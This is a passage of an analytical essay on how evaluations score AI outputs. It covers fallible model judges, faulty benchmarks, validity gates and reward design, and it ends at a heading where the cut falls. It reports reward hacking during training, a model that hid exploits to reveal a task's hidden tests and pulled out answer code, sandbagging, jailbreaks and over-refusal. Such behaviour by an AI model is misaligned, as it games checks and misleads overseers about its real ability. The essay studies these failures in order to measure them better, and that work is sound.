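A proof has no final answer for a judge to look for. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour et al., 2026) compared seven model judges with human experts on more than 1,300 proofs that five models had written for 272 university-level problems. The experts spent over 1,000 hours grading and passed 67.7% of the proofs, counting a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 as a pass.

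| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but it rejected 12.3% of the proofs they had passed, more than any other judge. Out of 100 proofs, about 68 of them sound, it would reject eight sound ones and pass 13 flawed ones. These mistakes largely cancel out in the pass rate, so an evaluator who compared only pass rates would greatly overestimate the judge's reliability.

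GPT-5.2 Pro was the strongest judge overall, but about one in six of the proofs it passed was flawed. Newer models may do better.

The errors also varied by field. On a 1-point scale, Llama 4 Maverick scored combinatorics proofs an average of 0.36 points higher than the experts did. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 points lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept routine steps in complex analysis without comment, while models mark them down. A correction based on one field could therefore make scores in another less accurate.

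Better instructions may not solve this. When Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro stricter criteria that penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them, its agreement with the experts hardly changed. The experts had not used these criteria, so a judge that followed the criteria closely should have agreed with the experts less. Ren and colleagues had the opposite problem with the related model GPT-5.2. It flagged 73% of solutions under their strictest rules, so they gave it an older version of the instructions.

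The choice of judge can matter as much as the instructions. On the same 300 solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 26.4% as hacks, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 25.8% and GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%. A majority vote gave 29.5%, and requiring all three to agree gave 22.0%. Replacing Claude with a weaker judge, either DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3.7-Max, made the panel agree less well with the experts.

### When benchmarks reject correct work

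A language model's low score may come from the test. In September 2026, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review the answers that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong. The graders in these benchmarks check accuracy, not validity, but they can reject correct work in the same way. On four of the benchmarks, the reviewers looked at all 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed:

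| Benchmark | Questions failed | Faulty question or reference answer | Correct answer marked wrong | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| All four | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

PHYBench and PRISM-Physics compare formulas using fixed rules, which often failed to recognise equivalent answers. In a problem about the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P, PHYBench's grader gave the model zero for answering P/(3√6), even though this equals the reference answer, √6P/18.

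Some reference answers were wrong. One question asked for the ratio of 1 − cos θ for two angles, and its reference answer was −√2. A cosine is never greater than 1, so neither part of the ratio can be negative, and the ratio can't be either. A simple validity check on the answer key could have caught this error.

After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.0% to 94.6% on PRISM-Physics and from 47.3% to 78.7% on HLE-Physics, for different reasons. On HLE-Physics, the researchers removed 86 of the 202 questions. The model had failed all 86 in the review run. If it had also earned nothing on them in the scored run, removing them alone would have raised its score to about 82%. Whether the increase is justified therefore depends almost entirely on whether those questions were faulty. On PRISM-Physics, removing questions could have raised the score only to about 18%, so nearly all of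 the increase came from better grading.

The corrected scores could be too high. On these four benchmarks, the reviewers looked only at answers the grader had rejected, so they could not find wrong answers it had accepted or faulty questions the model had happened to get "right". They also saw a preliminary review written by an AI system, which may have influenced them. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and disagreed on 56. In 22 of those 56, one of them attributed the failure to the model. A third reviewer settled each disagreement.

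Even so, most of the errors were probably not the model's. Ansari and colleagues cite a separate Anthropic review of CritPt, another of the six benchmarks, in which experts corrected 31 problem statements. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on Anthropic's corrected version. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.5% on Ansari and colleagues' corrected version, up from 32.3% on the original, although the two versions contain different questions.

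Software tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. It examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 82 (59.4% of those examined, or about 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. The true number could be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. Ansari and colleagues also cite OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), an audit of the harder SWE-bench Pro, as evidence of further defects.

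The maintainers in METR's study rejected about half of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. This means the benchmark can accept bad work as well as reject correct work. Making its tests more lenient would reduce wrongful rejections but let through more bad work, so its makers would have to rewrite the faulty tests.

### Missing and unreadable outputs

Sometimes there is nothing to check, because the model ran out of time, the connection failed or the software could not read the answer. The evaluator can count these cases as failures or leave them out, and the choice can change the score a lot. In the solution-hacking study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave no response to 22.7% of the questions because its reasoning became too long, and its reported accuracy was 45.7%. If this figure counts missing responses as wrong, the model was right on 59% of the questions it answered. If it leaves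 them out, the model was right on 35% of all questions.

When a model failed to return a proof, Gonzalez and colleagues retried up to three times, then scored it 0 if it still hadn't returned one. They argue that this reflects how the model would perform in real use. That is reasonable if the model ran out of time, but a failed connection is little evidence of how well it writes proofs. An evaluator who records the reason for each missing output can report the score both with and without failures such as lost connections.

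A truncated response is harder to classify because the judge can read part of it. Ren and colleagues told their judges not to treat one as clean, since the missing part might have contained the essential step. In a gated score, this instruction has the same effect as counting the response as a failure.

Missing values cause a different problem when the score combines several properties. MAGI combines its predictions with a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the total zero. It marks a missing prediction as impossible to evaluate, because replacing it with zero would discard a molecule that might be excellent, and ignoring it could let a molecule rank highly only because nobody had predicted its worst property. MAGI also keeps its pass-or-fail requirements separate from the weighted score, so good predictions cannot make up for failing a requirement.

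### How settings change what a pass means

The same test suite can be strict or lenient depending on its input. PoseBusters measures the closest distance and the overlapping volume separately for the protein, for organic cofactors (small molecules that help the protein work), for inorganic ones such as metal ions, and for water. If an evaluator gives it a file containing only the protein atoms around the binding site, six of these eight tests have nothing to measure, so every pose passes them, including one that sits on top of a metal ion.

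The two remaining tests can also miss collisions, because the file leaves out the rest of the protein. Researchers often crop binding sites like this to save computing time. For example, *Blending Experimental Electron Density Information to Protein-Ligand Interaction* (Park, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on cubes 16 Å wide, centred on the ligand, that include only the protein atoms within 10 Å of it. This suits the paper's purpose of predicting how strongly ligands bind and generating new ones. But if an evaluator tested docked poses against such a crop, a pose a few ångströms off could extend past the edge of the cube and overlap with protein atoms missing from the file.

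A pose could therefore be PB-valid in one study and fail in another, even if both used the same software and limits. Readers can compare the studies' pass rates only if each study lists the tests it ran and the atoms it included.

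## When should validity enter the headline score?

An evaluator who has built a check and measured its errors still has to decide how much its verdict should count. Suppose she tests four docking programs on 100 complexes each and counts the poses that are accurate, valid, or both. She then runs a standard repair program on every pose and has chemists judge which results would lead them to the right design decision. The numbers are invented:

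| Program | Accurate | Valid | Both (gated score) | Half credit if accurate but invalid | Useful after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 42 | 61 | 55 |
| B | 70 | 50 | 46 | 58 | 48 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 65 |
| D | 60 | 95 | 58 | 59 | 50 |

A leads on accuracy, but 38 of its 80 accurate poses are invalid. If the evaluator reports accuracy and validity side by side, B and C look identical, although B has 50% more good poses than C. Readers also have to decide for themselves whether A or D is better.

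C is the most useful program because most of its faults are slight collisions that the repair removes, but a validity gate ranks it last and D first. Most of A's faults are chirality errors, which the repair can't fix, and several of D's valid poses miss an important contact.

Half credit is one example of a graded penalty. If an accurate but invalid output earns a share λ of full credit, the score is

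E[CV] + λ(E[C] − E[CV]).

A validity gate sets λ to 0, and scoring on accuracy alone sets it to 1. A scores 42 + 38λ and D scores 58 + 2λ, so D leads when λ is below about 0.44 and A leads when it is above. An evaluator who chooses half credit because it sounds moderate is therefore also choosing to rank A above D. Readers also can't tell from the total how many poses were both accurate and valid, since B's 58 could equally describe a program with 58 such poses and no other accurate ones.

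Testing the final use comes closest to answering the chemist's question. But it takes expert time, developers learn little from it about what to fix, and the results depend on this repair program and this kind of decision.

Reversals like these also happen in practice. *Group Ligands Docking to Protein Pockets* (2025) reports a method that beat DiffDock on accuracy but fell behind it when poses also had to pass PoseBusters. Its developers suspect that their poses more often had unreasonable distances between ligand and protein.

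### The case for a gate

Supporters of a gate point to outputs that nobody can use. *CogEvol* (2026), which describes models that make slides and interactive web pages for teaching, argues that a page students can't enter has no educational value, however good it looks. It scores pages on appearance, content, display on different screens, and interactivity, which has a weight of 0.3 out of 1.2. A weighted average alone would give 0.75 out of 1 to a page with dead controls that was perfect in every other respect, so *CogEvol* gives such pages zero.

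Multiplication can serve the same purpose when a requirement can be partly met. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that make long videos, multiplies a completeness score by a combined score for quality and process. A half-complete video can earn at most 50 points out of 100. If the benchmark averaged the two scores, perfect quality would raise that video to 75.

Supporters also point out that readers tend to look at one number. If the 2023 docking comparison had put a validity column beside the RMSD figure, careful readers would have noticed the problem, but others would still have repeated a ranking that counted invalid molecules as successes.

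Supporters also argue that side-by-side figures don't show the joint rate, as with B and C. An evaluator can publish that rate without ranking systems by it. *OMTRA* (2025), which presents a model for drug design, reports the share of poses within 2 Å and the share that are within 2 Å and pass every PoseBusters check. It labels the joint share "%PB-Valid", which a reader could easily mistake for the validity rate.

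### Objections to a gate

A validity gate can give zero for a fault that software repairs automatically. *CogEvol* tested the base model for its larger system on 120 slide requests, and none of the slides passed a strict format check. After software standardised the field names and other details, 118 displayed correctly. Their content scored 91.7 out of 100 and their layout only 41.5. A gate on the raw files would have hidden both scores.

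Supporters can reply that the check should come after the repair, as long as every system gets the same repair and the evaluator reports the resources it uses. For docking, the PoseBusters data include an energy-minimised copy of each standard pose, according to *Molecular Embedding-Based Algorithm Selection in Protein-Ligand Docking* (2025), so an evaluator can calculate the gated score before and after repair.

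All-or-nothing scoring can also hide progress. If a developer fixes nine of the ten faults in every output, the gated score remains zero. Some evaluators therefore give partial credit. Llompart and colleagues can reward their drug-design agent for the fraction of 12 PoseBusters checks that a molecule passes, and they separately record whether it passed all 12. The fractions ranged from 0.833 to 1, so every molecule passed at least ten checks, and a broken molecule looks nearly perfect when judged by the fraction alone.

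*InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that maintain computer infrastructure, weights each check by how often agents fail it. If a share p of attempts pass, the weight is (1 − p) + 0.1. A check that no attempt passes has a weight of 1.1, and one that 95% of attempts pass has a weight of 0.15. This helps separate strong agents from weak ones, but an easy check can still be important. Suppose the easy check confirms that the agent has not deleted the backups. An agent that deletes them would lose about a seventh as much credit as one that fails the hardest repair. A developer can use partial credit to track progress and still require agents to pass the few most important checks for the headline score.

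A bad check can make a good accuracy metric worse. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) penalises the whole task for violations such as a solar plant design that produces too little power. Its makers audited the rules and found two false alarms, one of which had treated a valid negative elasticity as an impossible negative count. Correcting them changed no scores. The audit also found that the reference answer to a problem about a dragon dance broke the problem's speed limit. The answer would have moved one handle at 2.26 metres per second when the limit was 2, because its calculation had considered only whole seconds and missed a peak between them.

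Whether a gate helps despite such mistakes depends on how common the fault is. Suppose a check catches 80% of invalid outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of valid ones. If 500 of 1,000 accurate outputs are invalid, the gate misses 100 and wrongly rejects 50, for 150 mistakes. Accuracy alone would make 500. If only 50 are invalid, the gate misses 10 and wrongly rejects 95, for 105 mistakes compared with 50 for accuracy alone. In general, if r is the invalid share of accurate outputs, s the share of those that the check catches and f the share of valid ones it rejects, the gate makes fewer mistakes when

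r > f/(f + s).

Here the threshold is about 11%.

Finally, a constraint may matter to some users but not others, as with the non-conservative force fields that worked well for relaxing crystals. An evaluator can state which use the headline score is meant for and publish results for each output, so that other users can apply their own rules. *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for auditing agents' reasoning, applies its non-negotiable requirements first and scores only what passes. It also requires anyone who reports the single score to publish the score's components and a list of failed requirements.

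### Graded penalties that reward doing less

A graded penalty is less harsh than a gate, but it can make an incomplete output score higher than a complete one. The leaderboard of CARLA, a driving simulator, multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. In version 2.0, each infraction multiplied that penalty by a fraction. Suppose a car runs one stop sign per kilometre on a 10-kilometre route, and each infraction multiplies its score by 0.8. If the car finishes, it scores 100 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 10.7. If it stops halfway, it scores 50 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 16.4.

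*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) identified this incentive to stop early, and developers could exploit it. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that version 2.1 changed the penalty to encourage cars to finish. *Safety2Drive* (2025) uses a formula that removes the incentive in this example:

P = 1/(1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ),

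where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is their severity. With its coefficient of 0.25 for a stop sign, the car earns 22.2 for half the route and 28.6 for all of it.

The coefficient for hitting a pedestrian is 1.0, so a car that hits one pedestrian and finishes the route with no other infraction scores 50, the same as a car that drives perfectly but stops halfway. Many people would consider this a reason for a gate on pedestrian collisions. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes an alternative metric from another driving benchmark, the share of scenarios the car handles correctly, which doesn't measure how severe the failures were.

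Document transcription has a similar problem. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a penalty for short outputs can give an empty output a higher reward than half a page of correct text. The developers instead multiply the credit for content by a factor that falls when the output is too short. Half a page of correct text then gets reduced credit, while an empty output gets none because it has no content.

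### What happens when developers train towards the score

These comparisons treat the systems as fixed, but developers change their systems to raise the score. In reinforcement learning, they automate this by having a program reward some outputs and adjusting the model to produce more like them. So evaluators also have to consider what the scoring rule will encourage.

*CogEvol* first rewarded interactive pages based on judgements of their screenshots and content. When games became a third of the training batch in one run, their scores fell by 12.1 points. The model had learned to make games that had attractive opening screens but didn't respond to the player. The developers then added a program that operates each page in a browser and records whether anything changes, ignoring animations that run by themselves. The program gives a page zero if none of the controls it can operate has any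 effect, or if a simulation stays blank after the start button is pressed. When the developers retrained from the same starting point with the same data, game scores rose by 5.8 points.

The screenshots had concealed most of the larger model's decline. Under the old scoring, training seemed to have lowered its game score by 9.7 points. Under the new scoring, its score fell by about 36 points, to 18.8, while a model trained with the new reward scored 57.6.

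The team accepts that the gate disagrees with people. In a sample of 128 pages rated by hand, the gate gave zero to 18, and the human rater gave some credit to 13 of those. The team calls the gate a "gradient-suppression mechanism", meant to stop the model from earning reward for dead pages rather than to measure quality. It describes the disagreement on these pages as large, but their reported average rating of 0.32 out of 5 is close to the gate's zero. When the team added the gate and the other automatic measurements to the quality judges, rank correlation with the human ratings rose slightly, from 0.741 to 0.749, but linear correlation fell from 0.715 to 0.675.

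A more serious limitation is that the benchmark uses the same scoring as the training, which favours the trained model. Other evidence supports the benchmark result but is weaker. Human testers found 6 of 24 pages unusable before the change and 3 of 30 afterwards, though the requests differed somewhat. On an outside set of 127 topics, the number of pages that ran without browser errors rose from 116 to 123, while a measure of how well their structure matched an expert design fell slightly, from 57.96 to 57.50.

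The developers conclude that "what the reward cannot measure, RL [reinforcement learning] will quietly destroy". Other experiments support a weaker claim. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to explain why a security rule had allowed or blocked a request. The rules were simple enough that the researchers could compute exactly which features of the request mattered, so they could compare each imperfect check with the true score.

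| Training reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0.731 |
| Exact score | 0.871 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.667 |
| Only whether the decision is right | 0.714 |

An explanation that lists every feature always contains enough to determine the decision, so a check that ignores padding can pass it. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered, and this check's average score reached 0.94 while the true score fell. The harm recurred in all ten repeat runs, though its size varied. A check that confused closely related features did little harm, with true scores of 0.844 and 0.806 in two runs. When the researchers rewarded only the right decision, almost every answer passed at once, and 137 of 150 training steps taught the model nothing. That reward also did nothing to control the quality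 of the model's explanations.

Better grading does not protect qualities that the scoring rules leave out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical questions using rubrics, which are lists of criteria for each question. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded things an answer should contain, and under 9% concerned mistakes or unwanted content. A panel of three leading models then compared the original model with one trained using a strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when the panel had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

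In drug design, *PMO-Dock* (2026) took 1,335 molecules that four methods had optimised for docking score and found that 55.7% passed PoseBusters, compared with 77.3% of known ligands docked in the same way. Optimisation may have caused some of the difference, but the two groups contain different molecules, so the comparison can't show how much.

Training can also preserve or improve a property that the reward doesn't measure. *Unified Biomolecular Trajectory Generation via Pretrained Variational Bridge* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on docked complexes slightly improved the physical validity of the ligands and clearly improved that of the proteins. The most likely explanation for these mixed results is that training degrades a property when doing so makes the reward easier to earn. Citing every feature is easier than finding the right three, but distorting a molecule may not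 make it easier to place correctly.

Developers can often repair a check once they notice the exploit, but the score keeps rising until they do. In experiments with *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, a model learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code that confused the model judge. Adding a check on style stopped this. The rules for slides in *CogEvol* went through five versions, each fixing an exploit the model had just learned, such as making fake charts from styled text.

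### Held-out checks

Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel as a held-out check, meaning one that developers do not use to train or select their systems. When a weak model graded the training answers, its scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off, so the training scores alone gave no reason to stop. Of the criteria that the weak grader newly credited on medical questions, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%.

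Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explain why more data from the same check can't solve this. Suppose a check accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The training record shows which answers the check accepted, and it would be identical if all of them had been correct, so a monitor that sees only the record can't tell the two situations apart.

The researchers illustrate the problem with a small language model that replaces digits in a sequence according to given rules. The check looks only at the last two digits, and each prompt contains a hint with those two right and the rest wrong. After training, the check accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers also looked up the true verdict on a quarter of the accepted answers and used it to correct the training, 95.2% were correct. They had deliberately planted the hint and taught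 the model some wrong answers beforehand, so the experiment shows how large the gap between acceptance and correctness can become, but not its usual size.

The proof rules out a guarantee, but a training record can still contain useful evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model answer with the rubric in view, then calculated how probable those answers were without it. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score.

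Held-out checks have limits too. The researchers acknowledge that the panel might share the grader's blind spots. Training also changes the outputs a check has to judge. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checks for robot control, warns that error margins measured on a held-out set apply only while later outputs come from the same pool. The evaluator therefore has to remeasure the error rates on outputs from the trained system.

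A secret check on a public leaderboard also stops being held out if developers can submit many versions and keep the one that scores best. And when a system fails a secret check, its developer can't see why or challenge a mistake. A reasonable compromise is to publish the check that determines the ranking and use a hidden check, which allows few submissions and uses fresh cases, to test whether improvements in the ranking are real.

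Evaluators can find some of a check's weaknesses before anyone trains against it. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations of known quality, including padded ones, and measured how often each check scored the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half. The rate was 50% for the check that scored only the decision, which is no better than chance, and 21% for the check that ignored padding. This test takes little effort, but it covers only the kinds of bad output that someone thought to write.

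### Choosing a scoring rule

A validity gate is defensible when the accuracy metric can't detect violations of the constraint, violations are common among accurate outputs, a violation makes an output unusable, and the check makes errors less often than the fault occurs. The docking programs of 2023 largely met these conditions. The main doubt is whether the faults made the poses unusable, because energy minimisation repaired many of them. For a chemist who would repair poses anyway, the gated score after repair is therefore the better headline.

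The case for the gate on solution hacking is weaker. If the judges' measured error rates also held for correct answers, the gate would make fewer mistakes than plain accuracy only for models that hacked more than about 22% of their correct answers. For other models, the hacked share is worth reporting beside accuracy, with its margin of error.

Accuracy alone is enough when violations are rare among accurate outputs, or when every user can repair them with almost no effort. Using accuracy alone becomes risky once developers train on the score, so an evaluator who relies on it should keep sampling outputs for violations. Reporting accuracy, validity and the joint rate together suits a benchmark whose readers have different uses. A graded penalty makes sense if someone can estimate how much a fault reduces an output's value, such as by measuring the time a developer needs to tidy up a working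 patch. Before adopting a graded penalty, the evaluator should score an empty output and one that stops early to check that neither beats an honest attempt.

A test of the final use is the best choice when a wrong ranking would have serious consequences and the evaluator can run enough trials to tell the systems apart. If she can't test every system this way, she can test a few and check whether the score that takes less work to produce ranks them in the same order.

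## How should safety evaluations use validity checks?

A gate can only lower a score or leave it unchanged. This is cautious when a developer claims that a model is good at something, because doubtful successes don't count. But in a safety evaluation, the developer often wants to show that a model can't do something dangerous, so a low score is the favourable result. The gate then makes the developer's claim easier to support, because it removes successes that may have been signs of danger.

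Suppose a company has promised extra security measures for any model with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours or more (an invented threshold). METR's gated estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which counted cheating runs as failures, was 11.3 hours, so by that estimate the company could release the model without the extra measures. When METR counted the same runs as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. The company therefore can't rule out a time horizon of 40 hours or more with this test alone. Even the gated estimate is borderline, because its 95% confidence interval reaches 40 hours.

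### Reporting both bounds

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 100 times on tasks of one length. It succeeds within the rules 40 times, fails within the rules 30 times and cheats 30 times, and the automatic scorer accepts 25 of the cheating runs. She wants to know how often the model would have succeeded if it had never cheated. The answer is at least 40%, because those runs needed no cheating. It is at most 70%, which would be right if the model could have solved the task honestly in all 30 of the runs where it cheated. In general, if q is the rate she wants,

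E[CV] ≤ q ≤ E[CV] + (1 − E[V]).

Accuracy alone gives 65% here. This is slightly too low for an upper bound, because it counts five failed attempts at cheating as failures, though the model might have succeeded at those tasks if it had worked honestly.

An evaluator can claim that a model has a capability only if the lower bound is above the threshold, and can rule the capability out only if the upper bound is below it. If the threshold lies between the two, the test is inconclusive, and she should publish both figures and look for other evidence. To allow for chance, she should use the lower end of the lower estimate's confidence interval when claiming a capability and the upper end of the upper estimate's interval when ruling one out. METR's gated interval starts at 5 hours, so at face value its data would support a claim that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon exceeds 3 hours. METR gave no interval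 for the 270-hour estimate, so the data can't rule out a horizon of any particular length. METR used other evidence to judge that the model fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

The upper bound assumes that the model was trying in the runs it failed. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that a model could "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test, either because someone has told it to or by its own choice. Sandbagging would lower both bounds. Counting refusals as failures would also lower them, since a model that declines a dangerous task may still be able to do it. Evaluators can reduce the problem of refusals by testing a version of the model without the usual safeguards.

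The choice of constraint also matters. A synthesis that violates the laws of chemistry fails for everyone, so a test of dangerous capability should check for physical validity. A rule against reading hidden files applies only to the test, and a criminal using the model would ignore it. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol hide exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests, and extract source code that contained the expected answer. These runs are weak evidence of how well the model writes software, but an evaluator needs them to judge whether it could get around restrictions on a computer system.

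### Grading harmful replies by usefulness

Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Testers then try to get harmful replies anyway. A technique that gets past the refusal is called a jailbreak, and testers report the share of attempts that work as the attack success rate. The simplest way to score the attempts is to search each reply for refusal phrases and count every reply without one as a success. This overstates the danger when a model complies but writes something wrong, incoherent or useless.

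Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, gave the job to a model judge with a scoring guide. The judge decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The formula combines a gate with a compensatory average. A refusal always scores 0, while a very specific but completely unconvincing reply scores 0.5.

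To test the method, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies and used the median rating for each. On the scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overestimated the human ratings by 0.484 on average, and StrongREJECT overestimated them by 0.012. The phrase search also tended to rank attack methods in the wrong order, and its rank correlation with the human ranking was −0.394. The researchers had noticed the problem when they tried to reproduce a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4 and got mostly empty or incoherent replies.

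A convincing reply can still be wrong, and neither a language model nor an ordinary human rater can easily tell whether dangerous instructions would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse to answer questions on a topic such as school mathematics, got past the refusals, and checked whether the answers were right. If B is the model's normal accuracy and J is its accuracy on the questions it answered after a jailbreak, the "jailbreak tax" is

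(B − J)/B.

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of grade-school problems. In the worst case in that comparison, its accuracy fell by 91%, to about 8%. The largest relative loss across all the experiments was 92%, but some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy. How often a jailbreak got an answer had no clear relation to how good the answers were.

An evaluator therefore needs both the reply rate and the percentage of replies that are correct. Suppose one method gets replies to 95 of 100 requests, of which 10% are correct, and another gets replies to 30, of which 90% are correct. Counting only replies makes the first method look about three times as dangerous, but it yields about 10 correct answers and the second yields 27. She can multiply the two figures here, unlike the accuracy and validity figures discussed earlier, because the percentage correct is measured only among replies.

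How much capability a model loses when jailbroken also depends on the model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) found an average loss of 33.1% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. It recommends against relying on such a loss in safety cases, the arguments developers make for why a model is safe to release. A developer who used the 2025 figures to lower their estimate of a new model's danger could be badly wrong.

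### How much the grader matters

Counting all replies and counting only useful ones can give very different success rates. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to each of three small open models. For one type of attack, a search for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of eight attacks, while a judge following StrongREJECT's instructions gave 2.7%, the lowest. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 merely restated the request. The lower figure is probably much closer to the truth, though nobody has checked how accurate this judge is.

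Few studies measure usefulness. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Sixty-six reported attack success rates, but only three measured how useful the replies were. Twenty-three did not define harm.

They also applied eight graders from this literature to the same 1,040 replies, half from each of two models. The success rate for a model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the grader, while a human labeller put the two models at 4.2% and 5.0%. Which model appeared more vulnerable also depended on the grader. A paper that used only one grader could have reported a difference that the human labels don't support.

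As with the model judges that graded proofs, a grader's mistakes can cancel out in the total. The labeller found 48 harmful replies (4.6%). OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of these and wrongly flagged 45 others, so it flagged 58 in total (5.6%). More than three-quarters of its flags were wrong, and many of the replies it wrongly flagged were refusals that mentioned bombs. Wrong flags also add up when testers collect many replies to each request and count the request as a success if the grader flags any of them.

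One person made the human labels, and she had to decide what counted as harm. Under her guidelines, a reply to a request about weapons or hacking counted if it gave steps, even ones that wouldn't work. A fake news story counted only if it could plausibly cause harm. Counting all steps is sensible for avoiding missed dangers, since the labeler may not be able to tell which steps would work, but it overstates how often the model gave real help. Under the two-sided rule, the share of requests the model did not refuse gives a high estimate of the danger, and the share for which experts confirmed a useful reply gives a low one.

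### Models that refuse everything

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect safety result under all these methods. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most jailbreaking studies equate safety with refusing harmful requests, a view that other researchers increasingly question. A model that refuses to tell a pharmacist which two medicines are dangerous together may make a patient less safe.

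Evaluators can test whether a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones by pairing each harmful request with a similar harmless one, and giving credit only if the model refuses the first and answers the second properly. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that answers everything. A model that refuses at random with probability r scores at most r(1 − r), which never exceeds 25%. If the evaluator instead averaged the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, all three models could score 50%.

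The answer to the harmless request has to be useful, or a model could pass with a vague reply. Evaluators also shouldn't use a joint score to decide whether a model is safe to release, because a model that gives harmful help in 5% of cases is equally dangerous whether or not it also refuses harmless requests. They should publish the result for the harmful requests separately.

### Testing physical outcomes

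A correct written answer may not help someone who can't carry it out, so *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) assessed what people achieved in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet with language models blocked. Staff tested each sample against fixed criteria, such as the share of cells that were alive, without knowing which group it came from. Instructions that sounded right but didn't work received no credit, and nobody had to grade the models' answers.

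Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with the models cutting people's chances by three-quarters or multiplying them by 2.6. It is therefore not evidence that the models helped, but a developer can't use it to rule out a doubling of the risk either.

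The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without. They calculated that, at the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Success at all three tasks is a strict requirement, and it hid some progress. People with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of people without language models. After seeing the data, the researchers chose a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Partial progress matters more when testing for danger than when testing a useful product, because a determined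 person could work for longer than the trial's eight weeks or find help with the remaining steps.

The language models ran without safety classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges, so blocking can't explain the small effect. But the models were from mid-2025, and the participants were beginners with four hours of training in using them. Forty per cent of the people with access to language models never uploaded an image to one. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case. The trial is good evidence that strong scores on written biology tests overstated how much those models helped beginners, but weak evidence about newer models or skilled users.

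### Tests that the model recognises

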